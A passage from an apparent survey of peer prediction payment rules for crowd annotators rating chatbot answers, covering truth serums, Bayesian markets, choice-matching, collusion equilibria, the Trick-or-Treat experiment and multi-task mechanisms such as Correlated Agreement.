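Her report therefore only moves someone else's forecast up or down. The last two columns of this table show how likely she would think it that the peer reports "acceptable" if she knew the reference's signal as well as her own:

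| Reference's signal | Reference's forecast | Shadow if she accepts | Shadow if she flags | Her belief if she found it acceptable | Her belief if she found a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Flag | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

In both rows, the reference's forecast lies between her two possible beliefs. This is always true because his forecast reflects one signal, while her belief would reflect both that signal and her own. A favorable signal would raise her belief above his forecast, and an unfavorable one would lower it below. The two shadow forecasts are equally far above and below his forecast, so the one on the side of her real signal is always closer to her belief.

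The quadratic score, unlike the logarithmic score, guarantees that she prefers the closer one. She doesn't know what the reference saw, but honesty is best in either case. If she found a flaw, she expects an information score of 0.75 for flagging the answer and 0.60 for accepting it. If she found none, she expects 0.85 for accepting it and 0.81 for flagging it.

Every payment lies between 0 and 2, so no annotator owes money, and the requester can scale the payments to fit a budget. The requester can also score annotators three at a time and publish results as they come in, whereas BTS requires all reports to stay secret until the end. However, the method allows only two possible answers and still requires annotators to have a common prior.

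*Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, a companion paper by Witkowski and Parkes from the same year, lets each annotator hold a private prior. She forecasts a peer's opinion before she reads the chatbot's answer and again afterward. If her forecast of a favorable opinion falls from 80 to 60 percent, the requester infers, without asking her, that she found a flaw. The requester pays her for both forecasts by a proper scoring rule, using the opinion inferred from the peer's own forecasts as the outcome.

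The annotator has to give her first forecast before she reads the item. If she gave both forecasts afterward, she would do best to state her revised belief each time, leaving no change to interpret. A requester who decides when annotators see an item can easily arrange the earlier forecast, but a pollster cannot, because people already have opinions.

### More than two possible answers

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended the robust method, with a simpler payment, to the many annotation jobs that offer more than two choices. The requester picks one peer and compares the two answers. If they match, the annotator receives 1 divided by the peer's forecast for that answer. If they don't, this part of the payment is zero. She is also paid for her own forecast, using a proper scoring rule.

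This is output agreement with higher payments for rarer answers. In the running example, a match on "flag" pays 1 / 0.40 = 2.50 and a match on "acceptable" pays 1 / 0.85 = 1.18. An annotator who found a flaw expects her peer to flag the answer with probability 0.40, so she earns an average of 1.00 by flagging it and 0.71 by accepting it. One who found no flaw earns an average of 1.00 by honestly accepting it and 0.375 by flagging it. The requester doesn't need a prior, because the peer's forecast determines the correct payment.

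The method depends on what Radanovic and Faltings call the self-predicting condition: no one gives a higher estimate of the chance that a peer will report an answer than the people who hold that answer do. With two possible answers, the condition holds whenever the robust method's assumptions do, but with three or more it can fail. Suppose annotators choose between "no flaw", "minor flaw" and "serious flaw". Minor flaws are often a matter of taste, so someone who finds one may expect only 30 percent of others to report one. Someone who finds a serious flaw may expect 40 percent of others to call it serious and another 40 percent to call it minor. She then earns an average of 0.40 / 0.40 = 1.00 by reporting a serious flaw and 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33 by reporting a minor one.

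Radanovic and Faltings proved that some such condition is unavoidable for questions with three or more possible answers if the requester scores answers and forecasts separately and adds the two scores. They also proved that if the requester doesn't know the prior, no payment based on answers alone can guarantee honesty, even under the self-predicting condition.

### Bayesian markets

Aurélien Baillon, an economist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, designed Bayesian markets, in which people place a bet instead of making a forecast. He argues that many people find it hard to predict percentages, and that the BTS payment is so difficult to follow that most researchers who used it did not explain it to participants.

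Each annotator reports "acceptable" or "flag". The requester then draws a random price between $0 and $1 for an asset that will pay, in dollars, the share of annotators who reported "acceptable". Annotators who reported "acceptable" may buy the asset from the requester at that price, and those who reported "flag" may sell it to the requester. The requester sells only if most of those who reported "flag" are willing to sell, and buys only if most of those who reported "acceptable" are willing to buy.

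In the running example, honest acceptors expect the asset to be worth 85 cents and honest flaggers expect 60 cents, so trade takes place only at prices between the two, where both sides expect a profit. Someone who found the answer acceptable but flagged it anyway could only sell. She would want more than the 85 cents she believes the asset is worth, but at those prices the honest acceptors refuse to buy and the requester does not trade, so she expects to earn nothing by lying.

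If all annotators give the same report, one side of the market is empty and nobody earns anything. They could still agree to say "flag" when they mean "acceptable" and vice versa, which would pay as much as honesty. Baillon thinks such an agreement is unlikely, because the true answer comes to mind first and everyone would have to switch at once.

Both sides expect a profit, so the requester has to subsidize the market. An honest annotator gains on average half the squared difference between the two expectations, or about 3 cents per dollar of asset. An annotator who reports "acceptable" without reading, and buys at any price below 80 cents, expects to gain 2 cents. To make three minutes of reading worth 50 cents to an annotator, the requester would have to use an asset worth up to about $44 instead of $1. The annotator would then earn only about $1.40 per answer on average, but could lose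 almost $20 on a single bad answer by buying near the top of the range.

Baillon's version for small groups needs at least four people. Each person bets on the reports of three others, and the requester cancels the trade if those three all agree. The method also works when people's priors differ somewhat, as long as those who share an opinion have similar expectations. But it can handle only yes-or-no questions, because a market has only buyers and sellers. It also works poorly for people who see themselves as unlike everyone else, because they may expect their own opinion to be rarer than others think.

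Baillon has since developed other versions. Baillon and Xu (2021), in *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, let people bet on how an item's rating will compare with that of a randomly chosen item. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2024), in *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, study people who must give something up to get their signal, as annotators give up time. They find an equilibrium in which people choose to acquire the signal and then trade on it.

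### Choice-matching

Prelec returned to the problem with three coauthors in Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), *Honesty via Choice-Matching*. Their method handles any number of possible answers and does not need a large crowd. Annotators again give an answer and a forecast. Each then receives

λ × (her own forecast score) + (1 - λ) × (the average forecast score of the others who gave her answer),

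where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 and the forecast score is a proper one. By choosing an answer, she also chooses a team whose forecasts will help to determine her pay.

An annotator wants to join the team whose forecasts she trusts most. One who found a flaw believes that the best forecast for "acceptable" is 60 percent. She expects others who flag the answer to forecast the same and those who accept it to forecast 85 percent. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, she expects the flaggers to average 0.94 in a large crowd and the acceptors 0.8775, so she flags the answer. The difference of 0.0625 is the same as under the rule of Miller and colleagues, but here the annotators supply the forecasts themselves.

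Only a few people have to make forecasts, and the others can just give an answer and earn their team's average. The method needs at least two more forecasters than there are possible answers, so a yes-or-no question needs at least four. Cvitanić and colleagues also think the method is easier to explain than BTS, because anyone who understands how the forecasts earn money will understand how the answers do.

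The second task can be something other than a forecast. A company that wants honest ratings of a trial product could also ask each rater to pick a favorite from a list of existing products. The rater receives her own pick with probability λ, and otherwise the pick of someone who gave the trial product the same rating. She then has a reason to give the rating that people with her tastes would give. This works only if people who agree about the trial product also tend to like the same products on the list.

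*Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) presents a related method that also works for small groups and questions with many possible answers, without the self-predicting condition. It penalizes people who give the same answer but make different forecasts. Cvitanić and colleagues object that the method has dishonest equilibria that pay more than the honest one, and that everyone has to make a forecast.

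Choice-matching pays an annotator nothing unless the other annotators have together chosen every possible answer at least once. This removes the reward for everyone clicking the same answer, but on a five-point scale with ten annotators it would leave annotators unpaid in many honest rounds. The method also requires that people who share an opinion make roughly similar forecasts.

Some annotators may also join a team because they expect its members to forecast well, even if they don't share its answer. Cvitanić and colleagues give the example of an occupation survey in which a respondent might claim to be a labor economist because labor economists should be good at predicting how many people hold each job. Similarly, an annotator who found nothing wrong with a chatbot's answer might flag it if she thinks the people who find flaws are better forecasters.

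## How annotators can be paid for saying nothing, 2009 to 2014

Each of these rules aims to make honesty an equilibrium, but there are others. Suppose all the annotators in the running example click "acceptable" on every answer without reading it. Under the first peer prediction rule, with the quadratic score, each of them earns 0.9775, while honest annotators earn 0.85 on average. No annotator gains by switching alone, because one who flags an answer that her peer accepts earns only 0.84. Everyone clicking "flag" on every answer is also an equilibrium, although it pays only 0.64.

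Such an equilibrium is uninformative because the annotators' reports don't depend on what they saw. When everyone clicks "acceptable", the requester pays more than it would for honest work and learns nothing about the chatbot.

### Why the problem is general

Waggoner and Chen proved in 2013 that practically every rule of this kind has an uninformative equilibrium. If annotators could not see the chatbot's answers, they would still have buttons to click and payments that depend on everybody's clicks. John Nash proved that any such game with a finite number of choices has an equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random. That equilibrium remains one when the annotators can see the answers. If her peers' clicks do not depend on the answer, reading it does not help an annotator predict their clicks, so she cannot use it to earn more. Waggoner and Chen found no published rule that avoided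 the problem.

The proof leaves open whether saying nothing pays better than honesty. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain why it always does when annotators have two buttons and the requester compares each annotator with one peer. Honesty is a strict equilibrium only if an annotator earns more by matching her peer's report than by contradicting it, whichever button the peer clicks. So if honest annotators who disagreed were each paid what they would have earned by matching their peer, average pay would rise, in the running example from 0.85 to 0.91. Every payment would then be either 0.9775, the amount for agreeing on "acceptable", or 0.64, the amount for agreeing on "flag". The average cannot exceed the larger amount, so annotators who all click the better-paid button every time earn more than they would by being honest.

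### Collusion, convergence and relabeling

Annotators can talk to each other and agree on which button to click. Jurca and Faltings imagine a public blog that works out the most profitable plan and posts it for anyone to follow. Crowd workers do discuss tasks and review requesters on web forums. It is even worse for the requester if annotators talk after reading the answer they are judging. An annotator who knows what her peers will report also knows what each button will pay, so she does best to click the better-paid one regardless of what she saw. Jurca and Faltings proved that in that case no payment rule can make honesty strictly better than lying.

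Annotators can also end up all clicking the same button without communicating. Someone who suspects that her peers aren't reading will guess that they click "acceptable", since it is usually right, and will do best to click it too. She may not intend to collude. In the drift that Frongillo and colleagues derived, people near a threshold shift their reports toward the likelier answer, until everyone gives the same report.

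Annotators could also consistently swap the two labels, which Baillon thought unlikely in his markets. Their reports would still contain all their information, and a requester who noticed could swap them back. Under the first peer prediction rule, the swap isn't an equilibrium in the running example, because the requester's forecasts assume that most answers are acceptable. An annotator who found a flaw would expect about 0.56 for swapping the labels as planned and 0.72 for flagging the answer.

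A requester who doesn't know the common prior lacks this protection. Honest ratings of a chatbot that annotators find acceptable 80 percent of the time look just like swapped ratings of one that they find acceptable 20 percent of the time, so the requester has to pay the same for both. Under the Bayesian truth serum, for example, annotators who swap the labels in both their answers and their forecasts earn exactly what honest annotators earn. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* proves that, for a large class of rules that work without the prior, honesty can never pay strictly more than every such relabeling.

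### Scoring against several peers

Jurca and Faltings looked for payments that would make unanimity unattractive. Even the best product occasionally disappoints someone, so they proposed to pay the most for a report that agrees with all but one of the others. In the running example, four annotators could read each answer and earn the following amounts:

| Number of the other three who accept | She accepts | She flags |
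|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.01 | $0 |
| 1 | $0 | $2.00 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 3 | $0 | $0.01 |

If the other annotators are honest, an annotator who finds the answer acceptable can expect to earn 25 cents for accepting it and 14 cents for flagging it. One who finds a flaw can expect 54 cents for flagging the answer and 27 cents for accepting it. Honest annotators earn about 31 cents on average. If all four click "acceptable", they earn nothing, and any one of them could earn a cent by flagging the answer instead.

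The method needs at least four people, so that each has three peers. Flagging has to pay more than accepting when a certain number of peers accept, and accepting has to pay more when some higher number do. Neither number can be zero or all of the peers, because unanimity would then be an equilibrium again. With three peers, the two numbers can be one and two, but with two peers, only one is available.

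Protecting against collusion also raises the payments. In an example from Jurca and Faltings, clients rate a plumber, and honesty has to pay at least $1 more than lying. When the requester compares each client with one other, the largest payment is $2.62. With four clients, it rises to $12.37 if the requester rules out every equilibrium in which all of them follow the same dishonest plan, but only to $4.52 if the requester allows such equilibria and makes them pay less than honesty.

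These payments rule out unanimous plans, but annotators can still agree to give different reports. For example, three of them can always accept while the fourth always flags. The three then earn $1 per answer and the fourth earns a cent, and none of them gains by switching alone. Jurca and Faltings proved that the requester cannot rule out both kinds of plan at once. If honesty is an equilibrium, so is some plan, unanimous or split, in which each annotator gives the same report whatever the answer. A split is harder to organize than unanimity because each annotator has to know which report to give, and the fourth may refuse because she would earn 31 cents if everyone were honest. But four people who judge many answers together could take turns in the low-paid role.

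The requester can eliminate the split plans by making the one-cent payments for unanimity instead of lone dissent. Among plans in which annotators don't choose at random, the only equilibria left are then honesty and the two unanimous ones, which pay a cent. Jurca and Faltings did not analyze plans with random choices. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) later covered random plans too, with a version of peer prediction in which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium.

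Collusion is easier to prevent when the requester can count on some annotators to be honest. In simulations of 5,000 random settings, Jurca and Faltings found that protection against collusion cost almost nothing as long as less than a third of the group colluded, but its cost rose steeply beyond that. Someone who operates several accounts is harder to deter, because she cares only about their combined earnings. With six reports on the plumber, payments of up to about $46 would deter someone who controls three of them, but if she controls five, the largest payment would have to be $5,569. No payment rule can prevent collusion if all the annotators take part and share their earnings.

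### The trick-or-treat experiment

Until 2014, nobody had tested whether people paid by peer prediction settle into one of these equilibria. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this on Mechanical Turk in *Trick or Treat*, using rules of the kind Jurca and Faltings had designed. They presented the theory as a story about Halloween. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Both types give out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's make up 20 percent of the candies at a type A house and 70 percent at a type B house. Each child secretly receives one candy at random. A clown then asks all the children which candy they got and pays them according to their claims.

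Each player's candy is the signal, and the player's claim about it is the report. Because the players all read the same story, they had a common prior, which theorists usually have to assume. A player with M&M's should see a 0.59 probability that another player also has M&M's, and a player with gummy bears should see a 0.66 probability of a match. Even plain output agreement would therefore have made honesty an equilibrium.

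Gao and colleagues worried that workers would be honest only because they feared the requester would reject their work. The story therefore made clear that players could claim either candy and that the clown could not check. It used neutral phrases such as "making a claim" instead of "lying". Players went through an 11-page tutorial and had to pass a quiz. Of those who tried the quiz, 79 percent passed.

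They then played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners and could not talk to them. The screen showed the payment table and a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to her average payment per round. In all, 1,988 people played 861 games, and the analysis leaves out 37 games in which a player lost connection.

The experiment had five treatments. Treatments 1 and 2 had three players per game, and the clown compared each player's claim with that of one randomly chosen peer:

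| | Treatment 1: peer claims M&M's | Treatment 1: peer claims gummy bears | Treatment 2: peer claims M&M's | Treatment 2: peer claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.10 | $1.50 |

In treatment 1, honest players would earn 91 cents per round on average, while players who all claimed M&M's would earn $1.50. Treatment 2 paid $1.50 for agreeing on either candy, so Gao and colleagues hoped that players who couldn't talk to each other would find it hard to settle on the same one.

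Treatments 3 and 4 had four players, and each player's payment depended on the claims of all three others:

| Other players who claim M&M's | Treatment 3: player claims M&M's | Treatment 3: player claims gummy bears | Treatment 4: player claims M&M's | Treatment 4: player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
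| 3 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.15 | $0.10 |

In treatment 3, unanimity was not an equilibrium, because any player could raise her payment from 80 to 90 cents by switching to the other claim. Three players could still earn $1.50 each by always making the same claim while the fourth always made the other. In treatment 4, unanimity was an equilibrium but paid 15 cents, compared with 50 cents for honesty. In treatment 5, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents per round.

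### How Gao and colleagues inferred strategies

An honest player and a player who always claims M&M's both claim M&M's when they receive them, so a single claim does not reveal a player's strategy. Gao and colleagues therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which each player's strategy was an unobserved state that could change. Each strategy was defined by the player's chance of claiming M&M's when she had M&M's and her chance of claiming them when she had gummy bears. In the model, she kept her strategy or switched to another after each round, with fixed probabilities.

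For each treatment, Gao and colleagues used a computer to find the four strategies and the switching probabilities that best explained the claims. They did not specify the strategies in advance. In treatment 1, players using one of the strategies found claimed M&M's at least 99 percent of the time whatever the candy, and players using another were honest at least 96 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues then worked out each player's most likely sequence of strategies and checked whether the players in a game had reached an equilibrium together. The model ignores how players react to one another, but a simpler comparison of the claims with each equilibrium gave almost the same results.

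### What the players did

In treatment 1, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8 percent at the start to about 46 percent at the end. A third of the players used this strategy throughout and another third switched to it.

The equal payments in treatment 2 slowed the move away from honest reports but did not stop it. About 32 percent of players began honestly, twice as many as in treatment 1, but by the end all players in 36 percent of games were claiming gummy bears. The payment table did not favor gummy bears, but they made up 55 percent of the candies, and players wrote in the exit survey that they had deliberately settled on them because they were slightly more common. In both treatments, no more than 5 percent of games ended at the truthful equilibrium.

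The four-player rules prevented simple collusion. In treatment 3, fewer than 5 percent of games reached an equilibrium with three players claiming one candy and one claiming the other. In treatment 4, fewer than 2 percent ended with everyone claiming M&M's, and none ended with everyone claiming gummy bears. But no game in either treatment reached the truthful equilibrium. More than half of the players in treatment 3 used a strategy close to flipping a coin, perhaps because they did not understand the payments.

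The absence of honest games is not very surprising, because all four players had to be honest at once. About 20 percent of the players in treatment 3 were honest throughout. With random grouping, all four members would have been honest in only about one group in 600. The low share of honest players matters more, since two-thirds of the players on flat pay were honest throughout. Flat pay also cost less than treatments 1 and 2, whose players earned an average of $1.13 and $1.05 per round.

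### What carries over to annotation

Lehmann concludes from the experiment that peer prediction made things worse. Gao and colleagues limit that conclusion to situations where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic play. Their players saw the candy on the screen and only had to say what it was. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice on flat pay, and that the payment tables prompted people to look for something better. For an annotator on flat pay, clicking without reading is easier than honesty, so the success of flat pay in this experiment is weak evidence that it would work for annotation. The collusion in treatments 1 and 2 is more worrying, because annotators who all click the same button would also avoid the reading.

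Other features of the experiment made collusion easier than it would be in most annotation jobs. Players had the same partners for up to 30 rounds and could see both the payment table and what those partners had claimed. A company can assign different peers to each answer and keep reports secret. Gao and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment with new partners in every round and with a task in which honesty takes more effort.

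The comparison with flat pay is also flawed. The players on flat pay were alone and saw nobody else's claims, so they had no one to imitate, which may explain some of the difference in honesty. Gao and colleagues also ran the treatments one after another and used earlier results to design later ones, so each treatment may have attracted different kinds of workers.

### Is honesty the natural focal point?

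A focal point is a solution that people choose without discussion because it stands out. Miller and colleagues had defended peer prediction by arguing that honesty is probably the focal point, since raters have few chances to talk and many prefer to be honest. Gao and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test this defense. Their players could not talk, and many were honest when lying gained them nothing. Yet most groups paid by peer prediction did not settle on honesty, even though collusion in treatment 1 could add at most 59 cents to a player's bonus for the whole game. In treatment 2, the focal point was the more common candy, which corresponds to "acceptable" in the running example.

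Kong and colleagues object that players knew only the payments, and that nobody had told them about the truthful equilibrium. An actual surveyor would encourage people to be honest, but the story assured players that any claim was fine. The experiment therefore shows that honesty does not become the focal point by itself when people can see what each answer pays. It did not test whether asking for honesty would make it the focal point.

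The number of possible answers may matter too. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) mentions another study from 2014 in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016), suggest that people in that study found it harder to coordinate because they had many possible reports to choose from. Annotators who choose between only two answers would not have this difficulty.

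An annotator's preference for honesty could also help the requester if payments don't remove it. Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Unique Information Elicitation*, start from the known result that payments cannot make honesty the only equilibrium if everyone is selfish. They then suppose that people might have some intrinsic preference for honesty, even if they care more about money. In theory, payments can then make honesty the only equilibrium as long as people are not certain that everyone else is selfish. The players on flat pay give some reason to doubt that everyone is selfish.

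Even if most annotators start out honest, they may learn from their earnings to stop being honest. Suppose some annotators in the running example are honest and the rest always click "acceptable". If reading takes no effort, honesty earns more under the first peer prediction rule only when more than 69 percent of all annotators are honest. If reading takes effort and the requester pays twice the minimum that would make it worthwhile in a fully honest group, the share has to be above 84 percent.

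Shnayder and colleagues studied this kind of learning with replicator dynamics, a model in which better-paid strategies spread through a population. They based their simulations on peer grading in several large online courses. Under the early peer prediction rules, including the one by Jurca and Faltings, the simulated graders tended to all end up giving the same grade. Honesty was more likely to survive under rules that compare reports across several tasks.

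## Using many tasks to discount empty agreement, 2013 to 2026

When two annotators click "acceptable" on the same answer, the requester cannot tell whether both read it or neither did. Multi-task mechanisms use the annotators' reports on other answers to help settle this. Pay is based on how much more often two annotators' reports match when they judge the same answer than when they judge different ones. That difference is zero for annotators who click "acceptable" on everything and positive for those who read the answers.

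### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed the first such rule in 2013, for binary questions. In its simplest form, an annotator and her peer both read the same chatbot answer, and each also reads one that the other does not. Neither knows which answer they share. The annotator gains a point if their reports on the shared answer match and loses a point if their reports on the other two answers match.

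In the running example, two honest annotators agree on 76 percent of shared answers. When they judge different answers, both report "acceptable" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both flag with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68 percent of the time. An honest annotator therefore earns 0.76 - 0.68 = 0.08 points on average. If both click "acceptable" every time, each gains one point and loses one, for a total of zero. If only one of them clicks "acceptable" without reading, she also averages zero, because she matches her honest peer 80 percent of the time whether or not they judge the same answer.

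The rule also gives an annotator who has found a flaw a reason to report it. Suppose the requester uses each of her reports once for the reward and once for the deduction. Her peer will flag the same answer with probability 0.40 and some other answer with probability 0.20, so flagging it adds 0.40 - 0.20 = 0.20 to her expected score. Clicking "acceptable" would add 0.60 - 0.80 = -0.20. Flagging raises her expected score even though her peer will probably disagree, because he is more likely to flag this answer than a random one.

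Radanovic and Faltings had proved that a requester who doesn't know the prior cannot guarantee honesty with a payment based on answers alone. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid this limit by using reports on other tasks to measure how common each answer is. Each annotator only has to believe that her signals and her peer's are positively correlated. She doesn't have to forecast anything or share a prior with the other annotators.

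The requester needs some such source of information. Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, study a mechanism that takes one task at a time, rewarding annotators who side with the majority and fining the others. They work out which ratios of reward to fine make honesty worthwhile when most annotators are honest, but they acknowledge that their assumptions do not rule out all annotators ignoring their own signals.

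### What the subtraction costs

The average score of 0.08 equals 2 × (0.9 - 0.4)^2 × 0.8 × 0.2. Careful annotators accept 90 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones, and 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of good and bad answers. If only 2 percent of answers were bad, the average score would fall to about 0.01, and each point would have to be worth about eight times as much. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the expected payment approaches zero as the quality of the items becomes certain.

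If reading an answer takes 50 cents' worth of an annotator's time, a point has to be worth a little over $6.25. She then earns about 50 cents per answer on average, but sometimes loses a point. To keep payments from falling below zero, the requester can add a point to each score, which raises her average pay to about $6.75. Under the same restriction, the first peer prediction rule with the quadratic score cost $22.90.

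Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if annotators differ in ability. Consistently swapping the two labels pays the same. Labeling items without reading them is still an equilibrium, but it pays nothing.

To eliminate that equilibrium, the requester can add a few trusted annotators who always read and report honestly. If 5 percent of peers are trusted and nobody else reads, an annotator who starts reading expects 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 points instead of zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh stress that any positive share of trusted annotators is enough and that the requester need not know who they are. But each point must be worth more when the share is smaller. At 5 percent, a point would have to pay over $125 to make reading worthwhile, and once everyone was honest, the requester would pay $10 per answer.

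### Paying more for rarer answers

The peer truth serum, which Jurca and Faltings had introduced earlier, uses division instead of Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction. It pays for a match in proportion to 1 divided by the frequency of the answer. The original version required the requester to know the frequencies in advance, and annotators could collude on the rarest answer. In the running example, annotators who flagged everything would each receive 1 / 0.2 = 5 per answer, four times the honest average of 1.25.

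Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, solved both problems by computing the frequencies from the annotators' own reports on a large batch of similar tasks. If R(x) is the share of report x in the batch, leaving out the annotator's own report, she receives

α × (1 / R(x) - 1) if she and her peer both report x, and -α if their reports differ,

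where α is a positive amount that the requester chooses. If everyone flags everything, R is 1 and nobody earns anything.

Before the subtraction of 1, an annotator who found a flaw expects 0.40 / 0.2 = 2.0 for flagging the answer and 0.60 / 0.8 = 0.75 for accepting it. One who found no flaw expects 0.85 / 0.8 = 1.06 for accepting it and 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75 for flagging it. Someone who hasn't read the answer expects 1 whichever button she clicks, so she earns nothing on average after the subtraction.

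Reading raises the expected score by 0.25, so α has to be a little over $2 if reading is worth 50 cents. If the requester also adds α to every payment so that none is negative, the payments are the same as in the cheap alternative to the quadratic score, which averaged about $2.50 per answer. The requester had to know the exact probabilities to use that alternative, but can calculate the peer truth serum's payments from the reports.

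The rule works for any number of possible answers if the self-predicting condition holds, as does the 2013 truth serum of Radanovic and Faltings. In an example with four answers from Radanovic and colleagues, an honest worker's expected score is 0.50 when α is 1. If the workers collude to merge the four answers into two, matches become more likely, but each remaining answer also becomes more likely, and the expected score falls to 0.33.

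Radanovic and colleagues also show that honesty can pay when 90 percent of workers answer at random, though how well it pays depends on what the careless workers do. Suppose that 90 percent of the annotators in the running example always click "acceptable". Flags become ten times rarer, but the chance that a peer flags a flawed answer falls by the same factor, so an honest flag still earns 2.0 on average. Reading is then worth 0.20 instead of 0.25. If the 90 percent toss coins instead, their random flags far outnumber the honest ones, and reading is worth only about 0.016.

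Each annotator can do just one task if the whole batch is large. Radanovic and colleagues also tried the rule on peer grading.

### When different answers go together

When annotators have three or more labels to choose from, subtracting chance agreement can reward them for being vague. Suppose they label 1,000 chatbot answers "no flaw", "minor flaw" or "serious flaw", and their honest reports are distributed as follows, with the numbers expected by chance alone in parentheses.

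| | Peer: no flaw | Peer: minor | Peer: serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own report: no flaw | 600 (490) | 80 (140) | 20 (70) |
| Own report: minor | 80 (140) | 90 (40) | 30 (20) |
| Own report: serious | 20 (70) | 30 (20) | 50 (10) |

If the requester pays for exact matches minus chance matches, honest annotators earn (110 + 50 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.20 on average. If they all report serious flaws as minor, they also match when one has seen a minor flaw and the other a serious one. This happens 60 times, compared with 40 expected by chance, so their average rises to 0.22. The requester can no longer tell which flaws are serious.

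Victor Shnayder, Arpit Agarwal and their coauthors proved in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that annotators can gain from such merging whenever two different answers occur together more often than chance and the table is symmetric, as it is here. They checked how common this is in 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 grading questions. About two thirds of the questions with three options had the problem, as did all of those with four or five, because graders who disagree tend to choose neighboring grades.

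Their remedy, Correlated Agreement, pays for every pair of reports that occurs together more often than chance, whether or not the two reports are the same:

score = S(her report, peer's report on the same task) - S(her report on a second task, peer's report on a third),

where S is 1 for a pair that is more common than chance and 0 for any other pair. In the table, "minor" with "serious" is such a pair, so honest annotators earn (110 + 50 + 10 + 10 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.22 without merging anything.

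No combination of plans can earn more than honest reporting, because the rule pays 1 or 0 for each pair of reports, and honest annotators collect every positive difference in the table and none of the negative ones. An annotator who always gives the same report earns zero on average, since the differences in each row and column add up to zero.

### Strongly truthful and informed truthful

Under Correlated Agreement, an annotator who has found a serious flaw earns just as much by calling it minor, because both reports pair with the same reports by her peer. The rule thus removes the reward for merging without penalizing it. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* distinguishes two guarantees:

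- A rule is strongly truthful if no combination of plans pays more on average than everyone being honest, and only consistent relabeling of the answers pays as much.
- A rule is informed truthful if no combination of plans pays more on average than everyone being honest, and every combination in which at least one person ignores her signal pays less. Other plans that make use of the signals may pay the same as honesty.

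The rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh is strongly truthful when there are two answers and signals are positively correlated. Correlated Agreement is always informed truthful. It is also strongly truthful if no two answers pair with the same set of reports, apart from some unusual relabelings. On a five-point scale where each grade pairs with itself and its neighbors, a 1 pairs with 1 and 2, while a 2 pairs with 1, 2 and 3, so the rule scores them differently. About half of the 104 grading questions met this condition.

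Shnayder and his coauthors argue that informed truthfulness is enough in practice, because annotators have a reason to do the work and no reason to lie about the result. This is reasonable if annotators prefer honesty when lying gains them nothing. A requester who particularly wants to find serious flaws may still prefer the peer truth serum. Under it, an annotator in the example who found a serious flaw expects 0.50 / 0.1 = 5.0 for reporting it as serious and 0.30 / 0.2 = 1.5 for reporting it as minor.

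To use Correlated Agreement, the requester has to know which pairs of answers occur more often than chance, but not by how much. A requester who doesn't know this can estimate it from the reports, by splitting the tasks into two halves and using the pairs observed in each half to score the other. Annotators gain nothing by distorting the estimate, because they earn the most when they report honestly and the requester has the correct list of pairs. With a finite number of tasks, the guarantee is only approximate. The number of tasks that Shnayder and his coauthors show to be sufficient grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so it is eight times as large for four answers as for two. It also quadruples when the allowed error is halved.

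### Paying for information

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck offered a general account of these rules in 2016. As Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, summarizes it, the requester should pay each annotator the mutual information between her reports and her peer's. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. In its standard form, due to Claude Shannon, it is the sum, over all pairs of reports x and y, of

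P(x, y) × log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))].

The mutual information is zero when the two people's reports are unrelated. For honest annotators in the running example, it is 0.028, using natural logarithms. If one of them hides half of the flaws she finds, it falls to 0.012. An annotator who has only her own signals cannot raise the mutual information by altering her reports, so she does best to report her signals honestly.

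But the requester has to estimate the true probabilities from a limited number of reports. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) points out that no fixed number of tasks is enough to estimate Shannon's measure correctly on average. In a small sample, even random clicks usually look somewhat related. The early rules of this kind therefore had exact guarantees only for an infinite number of tasks.

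Kong solved this problem by using the determinant. For a two-by-two table, the determinant is the product of the two agreement cells minus the product of the two disagreement cells. In the running example it is 0.68 × 0.08 - 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04. If an annotator always gives the same report, one row of the table is empty and the determinant is zero.

The determinant rule has three steps:

1. Two annotators judge the same tasks. There must be at least twice as many tasks as possible answers, so at least four when there are two answers.
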